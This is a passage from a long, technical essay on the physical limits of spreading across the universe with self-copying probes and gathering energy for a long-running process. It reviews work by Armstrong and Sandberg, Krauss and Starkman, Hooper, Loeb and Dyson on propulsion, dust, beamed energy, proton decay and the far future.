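where v is the speed it has to lose. Armstrong and Sandberg used values of u of 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.084 for fusion and 0.57 for the annihilation of matter with antimatter. A fission craft braking from half of light speed needs a million times the mass of its payload. At 80% of light speed it would need a trillion times, so each kind of rocket has a practical top speed. They also considered a craft with no main rocket, which would rely on the expansion of space to slow it down.

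| Means of braking | Launch speed | Launch mass | Galaxies reached | Energy given to craft | Sun's output used, 30 g payload | Same, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 1.1 × 10^29 J | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% of c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.4 × 10^30 J | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% of c | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 5.3 × 10^29 J | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
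| Expansion only | 99% of c | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 9 × 10^28 J | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The times assume that the launchers turn half the energy they receive into motion. Each galaxy gets two craft in the first two cases and 40 in the others, to allow for losses on the way.

The six hours in "Eternity in Six Hours" is the time the Sun takes to supply enough energy for the fusion version. It excludes decades of construction and billions of years of travel, and the launchers might not keep pace with the energy supply. Sending 1.5 billion craft in six hours would require about 70,000 launches per second. A coilgun accelerating craft at 100,000 times Earth's gravity would need to be about 60 million kilometres long to reach 80% of light speed, slightly more than Mercury's distance from the Sun. Spreading the launches over a longer period would reduce the launch rate, and Armstrong and Sandberg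 suggest pushing craft with lasers or particle beams to avoid building long barrels.

The last row of the table is the most optimistic. A coasting craft launched at 99% of light speed would take about 70 billion years to slow to a tenth of light speed, and it would fly straight through any galaxy it reached much before then. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest slowing down this way mainly for the most distant targets.

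### Why the two counts of galaxies differ

Armstrong and Sandberg count only 4.13 billion galaxies within reach of craft launched at 99% of light speed, while Ord counts 20 billion within reach of light. The largest part of the gap arises because Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies, which gave them less than half of Ord's density. Their craft also coast and gradually lose speed, so they reach about a third fewer galaxies than they would at a constant 99%. The expansion rates in their 2013 calculation limit even light to 15.4 billion light years, which accounts for a further factor of 1.2. The rest comes from Ord's rounding and the small difference between 99% and 100% of light speed.

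The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to count. It hardly affects the cost of reaching a typical galaxy, but it shows that any total of this kind could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Can so small a machine do the job?

The 30-gram payload is the boldest assumption in the plan, because it would have to survive the journey, find a landing site and build an industry from raw rock. No one has tested a machine of any size that can do this. An acorn is weak evidence that such a machine is possible, because acorns grow in soil with water, air and a suitable climate, and an asteroid has none of these. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge the difference but expect lasers, better sensors and detailed knowledge of chemistry to compensate.

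More recent work on self-copying probes deals mainly with how they would spread. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that a shortage of material would not limit the probes, because a planetary system contains far more than a probe needs to copy itself. This supports the plan only if a machine small enough to send can mine and refine that material.

A heavier payload raises every other requirement in proportion. With a 500-tonne payload, the fission version would need about 10^20 kilograms of uranium for its rockets. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains 3 × 10^15 kilograms, so the agent would run out of uranium long before the 938 years ended.

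### Braking after a billion years

The fuel a rocket needs rises steeply as its exhaust speed falls. Halving the exhaust speed squares the mass ratio, so a fission craft that needed a million kilograms per kilogram of payload would need a trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their fission rocket the least conservative part of the design because it has to extract 90% of the energy available in its fuel. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Sandberg said that if the fusion engine were 45% less efficient, launching the 500-tonne payloads would take a billion years instead of 11,400.

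The fuel also has to last. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years, so a fission craft that travelled a billion light years at half of light speed would arrive with less than a fifth of it left. The fusion design burns deuterium and tritium, and tritium has a half-life of only 12 years. It decays into helium-3, which can also fuse with deuterium, but only at higher temperatures. Antimatter doesn't decay in this way, but the craft would have to keep it from touching ordinary matter for the whole trip.

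A magnetic sail, a loop of superconducting wire, could avoid most of these problems. Its magnetic field pushes against the thin gas around a galaxy, creating drag. Sandberg cited calculations suggesting that a sail could slow a craft from 99% of light speed to ordinary planetary speeds in about two centuries. Alternatively, part of the craft could fly on ahead and slow the payload by shining a laser back at it. With either method, the plan might need far fewer resources than the table suggests, though the craft would still need a power source that works after billions of years.

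### How much dust is in the way?

At these speeds, a speck of dust is a bomb. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that their craft can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade. At 99% of light speed, a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram delivers that much. If the craft has a frontal area A and travels a distance d through space containing ρ dangerous grains per unit of volume, the agent has to send about

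R = exp(dAρ)

craft for one to arrive. For the most distant galaxies, they calculated that R is about 31, and they rounded it up to 40.

R grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as many large grains would raise R for the farthest galaxies from 31 to about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg's formula implies that nearby galaxies would still need only one or two craft each, since d is so much smaller, though they warn that this much dust would make reaching anything outside the Local Group "problematic". Sandberg told Muehlhauser that the local supercluster, which extends far beyond the Local Group, would remain within reach even if dust were 36 times denser than they had assumed. An agent could also divide a long trip into stages and replace its losses at each stop.

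The number of large grains is uncertain because they are hard to observe. Astronomers know much more about smaller grains, which block more starlight for the same total mass. In *Space races*, Sandberg cites evidence that large grains may be more common than the usual models suggest. Dust can be millions of times denser inside a galaxy than outside, and an unshielded craft might travel only a few thousand light years there before a grain destroys it. The agent would therefore have to set up its launchers outside the dusty disk of the Milky Way, or learn to shield its craft.

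With the assumed frontal area of one square centimetre, 35 tonnes of uranium would form a rod 18 kilometres long. Sandberg acknowledged in the interview that a very long, thin craft would start to take hits from the side. He considers braking the tighter limit for heavy craft, because they can carry shielding and withstand larger impacts.

### Would the solar collectors survive?

*Ground to Dust* (2025) studies what happens when collectors in a Dyson swarm begin to collide. Each collision scatters fast fragments that destroy more collectors, until only dust or gas remains. If the orbits are random, the typical time before a collector is hit can be as short as the orbital period divided by the fraction of the star's light that the swarm intercepts. For a complete swarm at Mercury's distance, that is 88 days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) likewise concludes that a full swarm with random orbits would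 destroy itself immediately. Even a swarm that starts out orderly needs constant steering, because the planets' gravity disturbs its orbits. Jupiter would destroy an untended swarm at Earth's distance within a few hundred thousand years.

The outlook is better for a carefully arranged swarm. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds that reflectors of suitable size and weight can hold stable orbits without active control. It also suggests using the pressure of sunlight to stack the orbits in parallel planes, so that fewer cross.

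These collisions are a serious maintenance problem for a process meant to run on starlight for billions of years, but they matter much less for the launch, which needs the swarm only briefly. A swarm covering 1% of the sky around the Sun could supply the energy for the fusion version in 25 days, and its collectors would typically last about 24 years before a collision, even in random orbits.

### A slower and cheaper version

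Most of the plan's difficulties come from its speed. A fusion rocket braking from 80% of light speed must start with a mass 460,000 times its payload's, but at 10% of light speed the ratio is 3.3, so a full 500-tonne payload would need a craft of about 1,600 tonnes. Craft coasting at 10% of light speed could reach around two million galaxies, and sending two craft to each galaxy would take about a minute of the Sun's output at Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies. The machinery would have to last tens of billions of years on the most distant trips.

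An agent might not need the swarm. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) proposes launching probes to the Andromeda galaxy by swinging them around small black holes that orbit the giant one at the centre of the Milky Way. According to the paper, the probes could reach about 10% of light speed using technology that exists or that present physics allows. They would have to pass each black hole with an accuracy of about a kilometre, and would navigate by observing how its gravity bends the light of stars behind it. Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so the journey would take about 25 million years.

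## Does more territory make one process last longer?

Reaching a distant galaxy doesn't make a process last longer unless the agent sends the galaxy's energy home or moves the process there. Until then, the galaxy adds nothing to E in the duration formula T = E/P and can only power a separate copy of the process.

### What gravity keeps within reach

Matter in the Local Group will stay available. *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure* (Nagamine and Loeb, 2003) reports simulations of how the galaxies around us will move as the universe's expansion accelerates. Within about 30 billion years, groups held together by gravity stop gaining matter. Much later, the only massive galaxy left within our horizon is the merged Milky Way and Andromeda.

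The nearest rich cluster of galaxies, Virgo, is about 50 million light years away and will not stay that close. Its gravity pulls on the Local Group, but too weakly to bind the two together. *SLOW IV* (2024) used a simulation built to reproduce our surroundings and found that the Local Group lies outside the region that will eventually collapse onto Virgo.

Over very long times, close encounters will throw some of the smaller stars out of the merged galaxy. Ord calculates that anything ejected this way could still return until it was about 17.3 billion light years away, so an agent would have plenty of time to fetch it.

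Krauss and Starkman (2000) argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that an agent can gather only a finite amount of matter by building something massive and letting its gravity pull matter in. Gravity can halt the expansion only in the region around an object where matter is dense enough. Far from any object, the expansion carries matter away. To use matter from beyond that region, the agent has to carry it home or turn it into something that travels.

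### Why nothing returns from beyond the half-range

A signal sent now can never cover more than 16.5 billion light years, measured at today's scale, so a round trip has to fit within that distance. If the outward leg is r billion light years, at most 16.5 − r billion remain for the return, so r can't exceed 8.25. A sphere of that radius has one eighth of the affectable universe's volume and contains about 2 billion galaxies. Craft could reach galaxies in the other seven eighths but could never send anything home, not even a message.

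Heyl's *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* derives the same limit for a rocket and calculates how long the trips would take. By clocks at home, a round trip to 90% of the maximum distance takes about 36 billion years, including 9 billion on the way out. A round trip to 99% takes 72 billion years, including 11 billion on the way out. The return takes longer because space keeps expanding during the trip. Energy from near the limit would therefore arrive tens of billions of years after the rocket left.

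Slower travel shrinks the range. If machines go out at a fraction f₁ of light speed and the energy comes back at a fraction f₂, the farthest usable distance D, in billions of light years, satisfies

D/f₁ + D/f₂ = 16.5.

D is 5.5 billion light years if the machines travel at half the speed of light and send light back, but only 150 million light years if they travel at 10% of the speed of light and haul hydrogen back at 1%.

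Hauling hydrogen at high speed takes most of the energy that fusing it would release. At 10% of light speed, its kinetic energy is 0.5% of its rest energy, and fusion would release only 0.7%. Stopping it on arrival would take more energy again. At 1% of light speed, the kinetic energy is a hundred times smaller. An agent could therefore haul fusion fuel slowly from nearby, but to use matter billions of light years away, it would have to convert the matter into light there.

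### The most energy that one place could receive

Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated how much energy an agent could gather by beaming it home. They imagined a shell of self-copying machines spreading outwards at nearly the speed of light. Wherever the machines find matter, they build converters that turn all of it into radiation and aim the radiation at the starting point. The converters might work by squeezing the matter into tiny black holes, which would evaporate almost at once.

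To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that the expansion is already exponential, so that the scale factor grows as e^(Ht) with a constant rate H. A light signal sent today can then never get beyond the horizon, at a distance c/H. Suppose some matter lies at a fraction x of that distance. By the time the machines reach it, the universe has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − x), and by the time its light arrives home, by a factor of 1/(1 − 2x). Expansion stretches light and weakens it in proportion, so the share of the energy that arrives is

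(1 − 2x)/(1 − x).

Two thirds of the energy from a quarter of the way to the horizon arrives. The share that arrives falls to a third at 40% of the way, 4% at 49%, and zero at halfway.

The matter inside the horizon has a total rest energy of Ω_m c⁵/(2GH), where G is the gravitational constant and Ω_m is matter's share of the universe's energy density, about 0.3. Krauss and Starkman concluded that an agent could collect 1/64 of this. One eighth of the volume lies within the half-range, and they put the loss from the weakening of the light at another factor of eight. That gives

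E = Ω_m c⁵/(128GH) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

The second factor of eight seems too severe, since even light from three quarters of the way to the half-range keeps 40% of its energy. Krauss and Starkman's integral lowers the density of matter in each shell to allow for expansion, but multiplies it by the shell's volume today instead of its larger volume when the machines arrive. This undercounts the matter, because the amount in a shell doesn't fall as the shell expands. Holding that amount constant, an average of about 36% of the energy gets home, and the total comes to 1/22 of the matter's energy, or 10⁶⁸ joules. Krauss and Starkman estimate that using the real expansion history, which is not yet exponential, would roughly double their figure.

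These corrections are small compared with the effect of the plan's optimistic assumptions. Ω_m includes dark matter and thin gas, which make up 98% of all matter and have no known use. The plan also assumes that all the rest energy of matter can be released, but *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) lists only two processes that do this, black hole evaporation and annihilation with antimatter. If the agent could use only the other 2% of matter, and got a quarter of its rest energy by dropping it into fast-spinning black holes, it would receive about 1/200 of the published limit.

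Storing the energy would also be hard. The published limit is equivalent to the mass of 2 × 10²⁰ Suns, and a black hole of that mass would be about 120 million light years across. To keep the store from collapsing, the agent would have to spread it over a larger region than that, many times the size of the Local Group, so the energy would hardly be in one place.

### Leaving the matter where it is

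An agent that wants computation could leave the matter where it is, run computers there and send back only the results. The weakening of light then matters much less, because a message needs little energy. But the computers have to finish before their last chance to report, which gives them a time of

(1/H) ln((1 − x)/x).

If cosmic distances double every 12 billion years, a computer a quarter of the way to the horizon has 19 billion years, and one at 45% of the way has 3.5 billion. Krauss and Starkman found that all the computers within the half-range could together process about one sixth as many bits as a computer at home that received the beamed energy. The extra dilution affects both totals, so correcting it hardly changes the ratio.

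The ratio compares two different limits. For the computer at home, Krauss and Starkman used the energy needed to process a bit at the lowest possible temperature. For the distant computers, they used the maximum computing speed for a given amount of energy. Neither limit describes a design that anyone could build, so the ratio of one sixth is weak evidence about which plan would work better in practice. They also found that if dark energy grew stronger with time, computing at home could be better by a large factor.

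An agent's best plan depends on whether its results have to be combined. Ord separates three goals. To perform the greatest total amount of computation, an agent should spread as widely as possible and compute locally everywhere. A parallel computation whose results must be combined can use only galaxies within the half-range. A serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before, is best run slowly in the largest mass that gravity holds together. A single long-lived mind or society resembles the serial case, because what it does next depends on what it has done so far.

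Ord doubts that distant galaxies would contribute much even to parallel work, because they would have to send their results before the era of isolation, while the universe is still relatively warm and erasing a bit takes more energy. On his figures, a billion galaxies might do no more before then than a single galaxy could do 500 billion years from now. Bennett and colleagues dispute the energy saving from waiting for the universe to cool. If they are right, the distant galaxies' contribution would be worth more, but it would still come early and would not keep the process at home running longer.

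*Extragalactic SETI* (2015) suggests that the long delays between distant collectors might make further expansion unattractive to a civilization that wants energy for computing. A message to Andromeda and its reply would take five million years, so two halves of a mind separated by that distance would behave much more like two minds.

### Moving stars home

Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, proposed moving stars to the Local Group. An expanding civilization would surround each star with collectors and use its light to push it there, where gravity would hold it against cosmic expansion.

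If all of a star's light goes into moving it, a star of mass M and luminosity L reaches a speed of

v = √(2Lt/M)

after a time t. A star like the Sun would reach 1.2% of light speed after a billion years. Heavier stars accelerate faster but burn out on the way, and lighter ones are too dim to outrun the expansion. Hooper found that stars of between 0.2 and 1 solar mass would suit the plan best. If speeds can reach 10% of light speed, a civilization starting now could collect them from within about 50 megaparsecs, or 160 million light years. With a top speed of 1%, the distance falls to 20 megaparsecs. The most distant usable star in his calculations is 65 megaparsecs away, still only about one fortieth of the half-range.

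To reach these speeds, the collectors would have to expel some of the star's mass, or another star's, as propellant. Reflecting the starlight in one direction would be simpler, but light carries very little momentum for its energy. The astronomer Abraham Loeb calculated, in an email quoted in Centauri Dreams' *cosmic engineering and the movement of stars* (2018), that a star pushed by a mirror would reach only about 30 kilometres per second. In ten billion years it would travel a million light years, which isn't far enough to get from one group of galaxies to another.

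Hooper's distances are upper limits because his equations assume perfect efficiency and cover only a star's acceleration. A star arriving at 1% of light speed would fly through the Local Group unless something slowed it down, which would use more energy and shorten the range. He also leaves the method of propulsion to the civilization.

In the abstract, Hooper says the harvest would increase available energy "by a factor of several thousand". The underlying calculation is of power rather than total energy, and compares the total starlight in the Local Group 30 billion years from now with and without the harvest. The factor is plausible. A sphere 50 megaparsecs in radius has 125,000 times the volume of one with a radius of 1 megaparsec, but Hooper takes stars to be 20 times denser near the Local Group than elsewhere. Dividing by 20 gives a factor of about 6,000.

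More stars burning at once give more power, but none of them burns longer as a result. By Hooper's formula, a star of 0.2 solar masses burns for about 560 billion years, but the Local Group already has many stars of a tenth of a solar mass, which burn for trillions. Hooper's method would leave stars that small behind elsewhere because they are too dim to move. If an agent only collected starlight, the last stars to go out would therefore be ones it had from the start. Gathering more stars would make the process last longer only if the agent took them apart and stored their hydrogen.

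### Moving the process to the fuel

Loeb (2018) replied in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* that no such project is necessary. He argued that no one knows how to move stars, and that Sun-like stars shine for only about ten billion years. The objection about lifetimes is weaker than it sounds, because the harvest would include much smaller stars, which shine for longer. His main point, which is stronger, is that gravity has already gathered the matter of regions tens of millions of light years wide into clusters, each containing as much as a thousand Milky Ways. A civilization could travel to one of these clusters and live on its fuel, moving from star to star.

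The nearest choices are the Virgo cluster and the Coma cluster, which is six times farther away. At 10% of light speed, the trip to Virgo would take about 500 million years. If the process is a computation, the agent only needs to send machinery that can rebuild it, and can leave the original running at home. The agent would give up very little by going to Virgo, because it would gain several hundred times as much fuel as the Local Group holds long before the Local Group's fuel was out of reach.

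A cluster provides a smaller stock than Hooper's harvest, perhaps a tenth as much, but the agent doesn't have to accelerate or stop any stars. The half-range and the limit on beamed energy apply around any location, so a process that moved to Virgo could in principle gather energy from its surroundings too, though the later it began, the less it could gather.

### How long each stock would last

Suppose a process draws a constant 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the Sun's output. The table treats the Local Group's stars as equal to 2 × 10¹¹ Suns, a rich cluster's as 10¹⁴, and the harvest as 10¹⁵, or 5,000 times the Local Group. These are round figures. The columns for stored fuel ignore losses in gathering the fuel and assume that it lasts until the process needs it.

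| Stock | Stars left to burn | Hydrogen stored and fused | All matter converted to energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Sun | 10¹⁰ years | 10¹¹ years | 1.5 × 10¹³ years |
| Stars of the Local Group | About 10¹³ years | 2 × 10²² years | 3 × 10²⁴ years |
| Stars of a rich cluster | About 10¹³ years | 10²⁵ years | 1.5 × 10²⁷ years |
| Hooper's harvest | About 10¹³ years | 10²⁶ years | 1.5 × 10²⁸ years |
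| Krauss and Starkman's published limit | – | – | 3 × 10³³ years |

Only the last column assumes total conversion of mass to energy. Krauss and Starkman's limit appears only there because most of the matter it counts is dark and can't burn or fuse. With total conversion in both places, and with dark matter and thin gas left out of both, the limit is about 20 million times the Local Group's stock. Comparing their 3 × 10³³ years with the 2 × 10²² years of fusion in the Local Group gives a ratio of about a hundred billion, but most of that gap comes from assuming total conversion and usable dark matter for the larger figure only.

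In the first column, extra territory adds nothing once the agent has a supply of red dwarfs, apart from any stars that form later. An agent gains much more from learning to store hydrogen than from leaving the Local Group. Storing the Local Group's hydrogen makes its run about two billion times longer, and moving to a rich cluster then multiplies that by another 500.

### When distant copies add time

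Most of the affectable universe can't contribute even to these larger stocks. Suppose an agent starts one copy of the process in each of a thousand rich clusters at the same time, and each cluster has enough hydrogen to power its copy at the Sun's output for 10²⁵ years. The copies' running times add up to 10²⁸ years, but the process still lasts only 10²⁵ years, because all the copies run out of hydrogen at about the same time.

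The agent could instead stagger the copies, running one while the others store their fuel and starting each as the one before it runs out. This would keep at least one copy running at all times for 10²⁸ years without moving energy between clusters, so even galaxies beyond the half-range could add to the duration.

Once the clusters are isolated, no copy in the relay can learn whether another is still running, so each has to follow a schedule fixed in advance. Each also has to start from a state saved before the isolation. This may not matter for a machine that repeats one task. A mind or a society would begin again from an old record, knowing nothing of what the earlier copies had done, and the agent would have to decide whether that counts as the same process continuing. Each dormant copy also needs a clock that still works when its turn comes. In their earlier paper, Krauss and Starkman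 argue that every alarm clock eventually fails, and that one in warm surroundings needs some power to run.

A process that draws a megawatt instead of the Sun's output would run for nearly 10⁴³ years on the hydrogen in the Local Group's stars. Claiming more fuel would make it last longer only if nothing else ended it first.

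## What would finally stop the process?

Even an agent with plenty of fuel faces other limits. The table lists the main ones, with times counted from now.

| Event | When | Status | Would more matter postpone it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies run out of gas for new stars | 1–10 trillion years | Predicted | Only as stored fuel |
| The universe reaches its lowest temperature | 1.2–1.4 trillion years | Predicted, if dark energy is constant | No |
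| The last red dwarfs go out | About 10^13 years | Predicted | Only as stored fuel |
| Protons decay | After 10^34 years, if ever | Lower limit measured, decay speculative | Slightly |
| Solid objects flow like liquids | 10^65 years | Predicted | No |
| Neutron stars and white dwarfs evaporate | 10^68 and 10^78 years | Speculative and disputed | No |
| Black holes evaporate | 10^67–10^100 years | Predicted, never observed | Yes, but they give less power |
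| The vacuum decays | Unknown, perhaps 10^139 years | Speculative | No |

### After the stars

According to *A Dying Universe*, once the gas runs out, new stars will form only through collisions between brown dwarfs, which are objects slightly too light to burn hydrogen. Stars born late will tend to have shorter lives, because earlier generations will have turned much of the gas into helium and heavier elements.

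The heavier elements could help in one way, by allowing an object with 4% of the Sun's mass to burn hydrogen beneath clouds of ice. Its surface would be at the freezing point of water, and it would give off less than a thousandth of the light of today's dimmest stars. If it burned all its hydrogen, it would last for more than a quadrillion years. Its output could still be a million times the world's present energy use.

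Over about 10^19 years, close encounters will eject most stars from their galaxies, and the central black holes will swallow the rest. An agent that has already stored its hydrogen could ignore this.

### If protons decay

Stored hydrogen lasts only as long as protons do. Many theories that unify the forces of nature predict that a proton eventually turns into lighter particles, such as a positron and a pion. Nobody has seen this happen. The Super-Kamiokande experiment in Japan looks for it in a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water, where a single decay would produce a flash of light. Its 2020 analysis found that the average lifetime is at least 2.4 × 10^34 years if protons decay into a positron and a pion. The limit is weaker for decays that are harder to spot, and Bennett and colleagues cite a general minimum of 10^29 years.

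Proton decay would greatly reduce the benefit of owning more fuel. Suppose protons last τ years on average, and a process draws power P from a stock E. Each year the process uses up P and decay removes E/τ, so the stock runs out after

T = τ ln(1 + E/(Pτ)).

When E/P is much shorter than τ, this is almost the same as T = E/P. A process using as much power as the Sun puts out would use up the Local Group's hydrogen in 2 × 10^22 years, before decay made any difference. A megawatt process would be limited mainly by decay. If τ is 10^35 years, the Local Group's hydrogen would keep it running for 18 proton lifetimes. With 5,000 times as much hydrogen, roughly what Hooper's harvest of stars would bring in, it would run for 27 proton lifetimes, only one and a half times as long.

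The decays would release energy, which an agent could capture to run the process. But this supply would shrink as the matter decayed, so the duration would still grow only with the logarithm of the initial amount of matter. The same is true of any store that loses a fixed share of its contents each year.

### Would dead stars evaporate?

If protons don't decay, white dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of burned-out stars, could last far longer than any fuel supply. One earlier estimate put the lifetime of white dwarfs at up to 10^1100 years. Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024) argued in *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants from gravitational pair production* that these remnants would evaporate much sooner.

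Quantum theory describes empty space as full of pairs of virtual particles that appear and quickly annihilate each other. Near a black hole, some of these particles escape as Hawking radiation and carry away the hole's energy. Physicists usually attribute this to the event horizon, the surface from which nothing can return. *Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation* (2023) proposes that the curvature of spacetime is enough to separate the pairs, even without an event horizon. If so, any object with mass would slowly evaporate.

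In their calculation, an object's lifetime is proportional to its density to the power −3/2, so matter a hundred times less dense lasts a thousand times longer. A neutron star would last about 10^68 years, a white dwarf 10^78 and the Moon 3 × 10^89. An agent could avoid the shorter lifetimes by storing its matter at ordinary densities.

Falcke and colleagues describe these figures as theoretical upper limits. Their model treats each star as an opaque ball of uniform density. It doesn't explain how a single atomic nucleus would decay, since each escaping pair carries off far less than a proton's mass-energy. There is also little hope of testing the model, because the Moon would lose only about one proton every 10^40 years.

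Other physicists doubt that the effect exists. *Comment on "Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation"* (Ferreiro, Navarro-Salas and Pla, 2023) applies the underlying formula to cases with known exact answers. For a purely magnetic field, which should produce no particles, the formula gives a probability greater than one that empty space stays empty. For certain fields in an expanding universe, it predicts particles where exact calculations find none.

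*Reply to "Comment on 'Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation'"* (2023) says that the critics mistook the formula for a lowest-order approximation, and it restricts the formula to situations that don't change with time. Ferreiro and colleagues answered that the formula again gives an impossible probability in one such situation, a universe expanding at a constant exponential rate.

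Boasso, Franchino Viñas and Mazzitelli (2024), in *Nonlocal effective action and particle creation in D dimensions*, identified a more basic problem with calculations of this kind, which leave out the requirement that a gravitational field vary quickly enough in time to create particles. They concluded that a weak, static gravitational field produces no particles, and cited separate calculations in which no energy flows away from ordinary stars. They allowed that event horizons may be an exception.

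This objection makes the lifetime for white dwarfs doubtful but does not challenge Hawking radiation itself. It applies less clearly to neutron stars, whose gravity is far stronger. Even if Falcke and colleagues are right, evaporation would come long after a megawatt process had used up the Local Group's hydrogen.

### Black holes and the vacuum

Sandberg and colleagues cite the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate that solid matter behaves as a liquid over 10^65 years, because its atoms slowly tunnel past one another. A machine lasting that long would need repairs just to keep its shape.

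Black holes would outlast most other objects. A black hole's lifetime grows with the cube of its mass, and the one at the centre of the galaxy M87, with six billion solar masses, should last about 2 × 10^96 years. Adding matter extends a black hole's life, but the power of its Hawking radiation falls with the square of its mass. The M87 hole would emit less than 10^-46 watts for most of its life, which could hardly run anything.

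The last event in the table could in principle happen at any time. The fields that fill empty space may not be in their lowest energy state. If they aren't, a small region could tunnel to a lower one and form a bubble that spreads at nearly the speed of light. Physics inside would be different, and nothing made of atoms would survive. The measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that our vacuum is unstable, provided that known physics holds at energies far beyond any experiment. On that assumption, *Scale Invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2018) estimates a lifetime of 10^139 years, with 95% confidence that it exceeds 10^58 years. Undiscovered particles could change the answer completely.

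Some copies of the process might survive such a bubble if they were far enough apart, because cosmic expansion would keep a single bubble from reaching them all. Gathering more matter in one place would not protect the process.

### Dyson's plan for endless thought

All these dates concern matter wearing out or breaking down. Dyson asked in *Time Without End* (1979) whether an intact society must eventually run out of energy, and concluded that it need not. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure rather than its material, and that cooling a mind and its surroundings by some factor would slow its thoughts by the same factor without changing its experience.

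A mind at half the temperature would think half as fast and use half the energy per thought, so its power use would fall to a quarter. If it cooled steadily as the universe cooled, it could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite amount of energy.

The obstacle is waste heat. The maximum power that matter can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the mind's power use falls only with the square. Below some temperature, the mind would produce heat faster than it could get rid of it. Dyson proposed that the mind hibernate. It would radiate heat continuously but think only part of the time, sleeping for a larger share of each cycle as it got colder.

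Krauss and Starkman set out the mathematics. Let the temperature T fall as t^-p, where t is clock time, and let the fraction of time spent awake be proportional to T. Then

subjective time ∝ ∫ t^(-2p) dt and energy used ∝ ∫ t^(-3p) dt.

The first integral grows without limit if p is at most 1/2, and the second stays finite if p is greater than 1/3, so any value between 1/3 and 1/2 works. With p = 0.4, each time clock time grows 100,000-fold, the mind's total experience grows tenfold and the energy it needs for the rest of its future falls to a tenth.

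Dyson's plan would undermine the case for expansion. If a finite stock of energy is enough for endless experience, premise 3 fails, because an agent with more energy would not last any longer. Extra matter might still help the mind shed heat, since a radiator with more electrons can work at lower temperatures.

### Krauss and Starkman's objections

Dyson wrote nearly two decades before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman argued that his plan fails in an accelerating universe, and probably in any other.

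A hibernating society needs an alarm clock to wake it, and that clock would eventually fail, as would the clocks in a relay of dormant copies. If everyone is asleep when the clock fails, nobody can repair it, and the society never wakes.

The mind also has to keep losing heat. In a universe that expands without acceleration, it would only ever receive a finite number of photons of background radiation, so it would eventually lose thermal contact with its surroundings. As it cooled, its thermal energy would also fall below the gaps between its energy levels, and it would almost stop radiating. Making the mind larger would narrow the gaps, but the mind would have to keep growing as the universe expanded.

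Krauss and Starkman's most general objection is that a finite system has a finite number of distinguishable states, so it can't have infinitely many different thoughts. To think something new, it must eventually erase something old, which takes energy. A system that only shuffled the same data forever might escape this objection. They didn't think that would count as life, but it could be enough for a process such as a machine that endlessly repeats one calculation.

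Dyson replied in a 2001 talk, *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, that the argument applies to digital life but not to analogue life, which doesn't store its memories as discrete bits. His model was the intelligent cloud of dust in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. No one knows whether such a cloud could think, or keep its memories intact for that long.

### The lowest temperature

Accelerating expansion defeats Dyson's plan more directly. It surrounds every observer with a horizon, beyond which no signal can arrive. Theory predicts that this horizon, like that of a black hole, has a temperature:

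T_min = ħH/(2πk),

where H is the long-run rate of expansion, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and k is Boltzmann's constant. Sandberg and colleagues put it at 2.67 × 10^-30 K.

The background radiation is now at about 2.7 K, or 10^30 times warmer than the minimum. Its temperature halves each time cosmic distances double, so it needs about a hundred doublings to reach the minimum. At 12 billion years each, that takes 1.2 trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues give 1.4 trillion.

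A mind can't cool itself below T_min just by radiating. A refrigerator could cool it further, but would use more energy than the lower temperature saved. The mind also can't draw power from the horizon's radiation, because keeping anything cold enough to absorb that heat takes more energy than the heat provides.

In Dyson's scheme, each moment of experience takes an energy of kQT, where Q measures the complexity of the mind. A stock E can therefore support at most

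E/(kQT_min)

moments, however long the mind sleeps between them. Krauss and Starkman take Q to be about 10^23 for a human, with a moment lasting about a second at body temperature. A single joule could then support nearly 10^22 years of human experience. That is an enormous amount, but it isn't infinite, and doubling the energy doubles it. Premise 3 is therefore true again, at least for experience.

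The minimum temperature does remove another objection, that a mind would eventually lose thermal contact with its surroundings. Sandberg and colleagues point out that this contact never ends in an accelerating universe, because the horizon's radiation never fades.

### Could anything pass into another universe?

In *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues accepted that no civilization can last forever and asked whether one could send its knowledge, or a device to rebuild the civilization, somewhere new. In some theories of the early universe, a region of empty space can occasionally tunnel into a state of rapid expansion and grow into a new universe with its own galaxies. A durable container holding the knowledge or device might happen to be inside such a region.

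Black holes would also appear at random out of empty space, about exp(10^122) times as often as new universes, so a black hole would almost certainly swallow the container first.

A civilization could instead try to create a new universe by making a small region of space collapse. For one common type of theory, Garriga and colleagues put the chance of success at about exp(−10^14) per attempt, and only some 10^13 bits could get through, about a hundredth of the text in the Library of Congress. Under other theories, the odds are better but less information could get through. The number of attempts needed would still far exceed the number of particles in the visible universe, so claiming every reachable galaxy wouldn't be enough. Garriga and colleagues see more hope in speculative physics, such as large amounts of negative energy, that would make tunnelling unnecessary.

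### Saving energy for a colder universe

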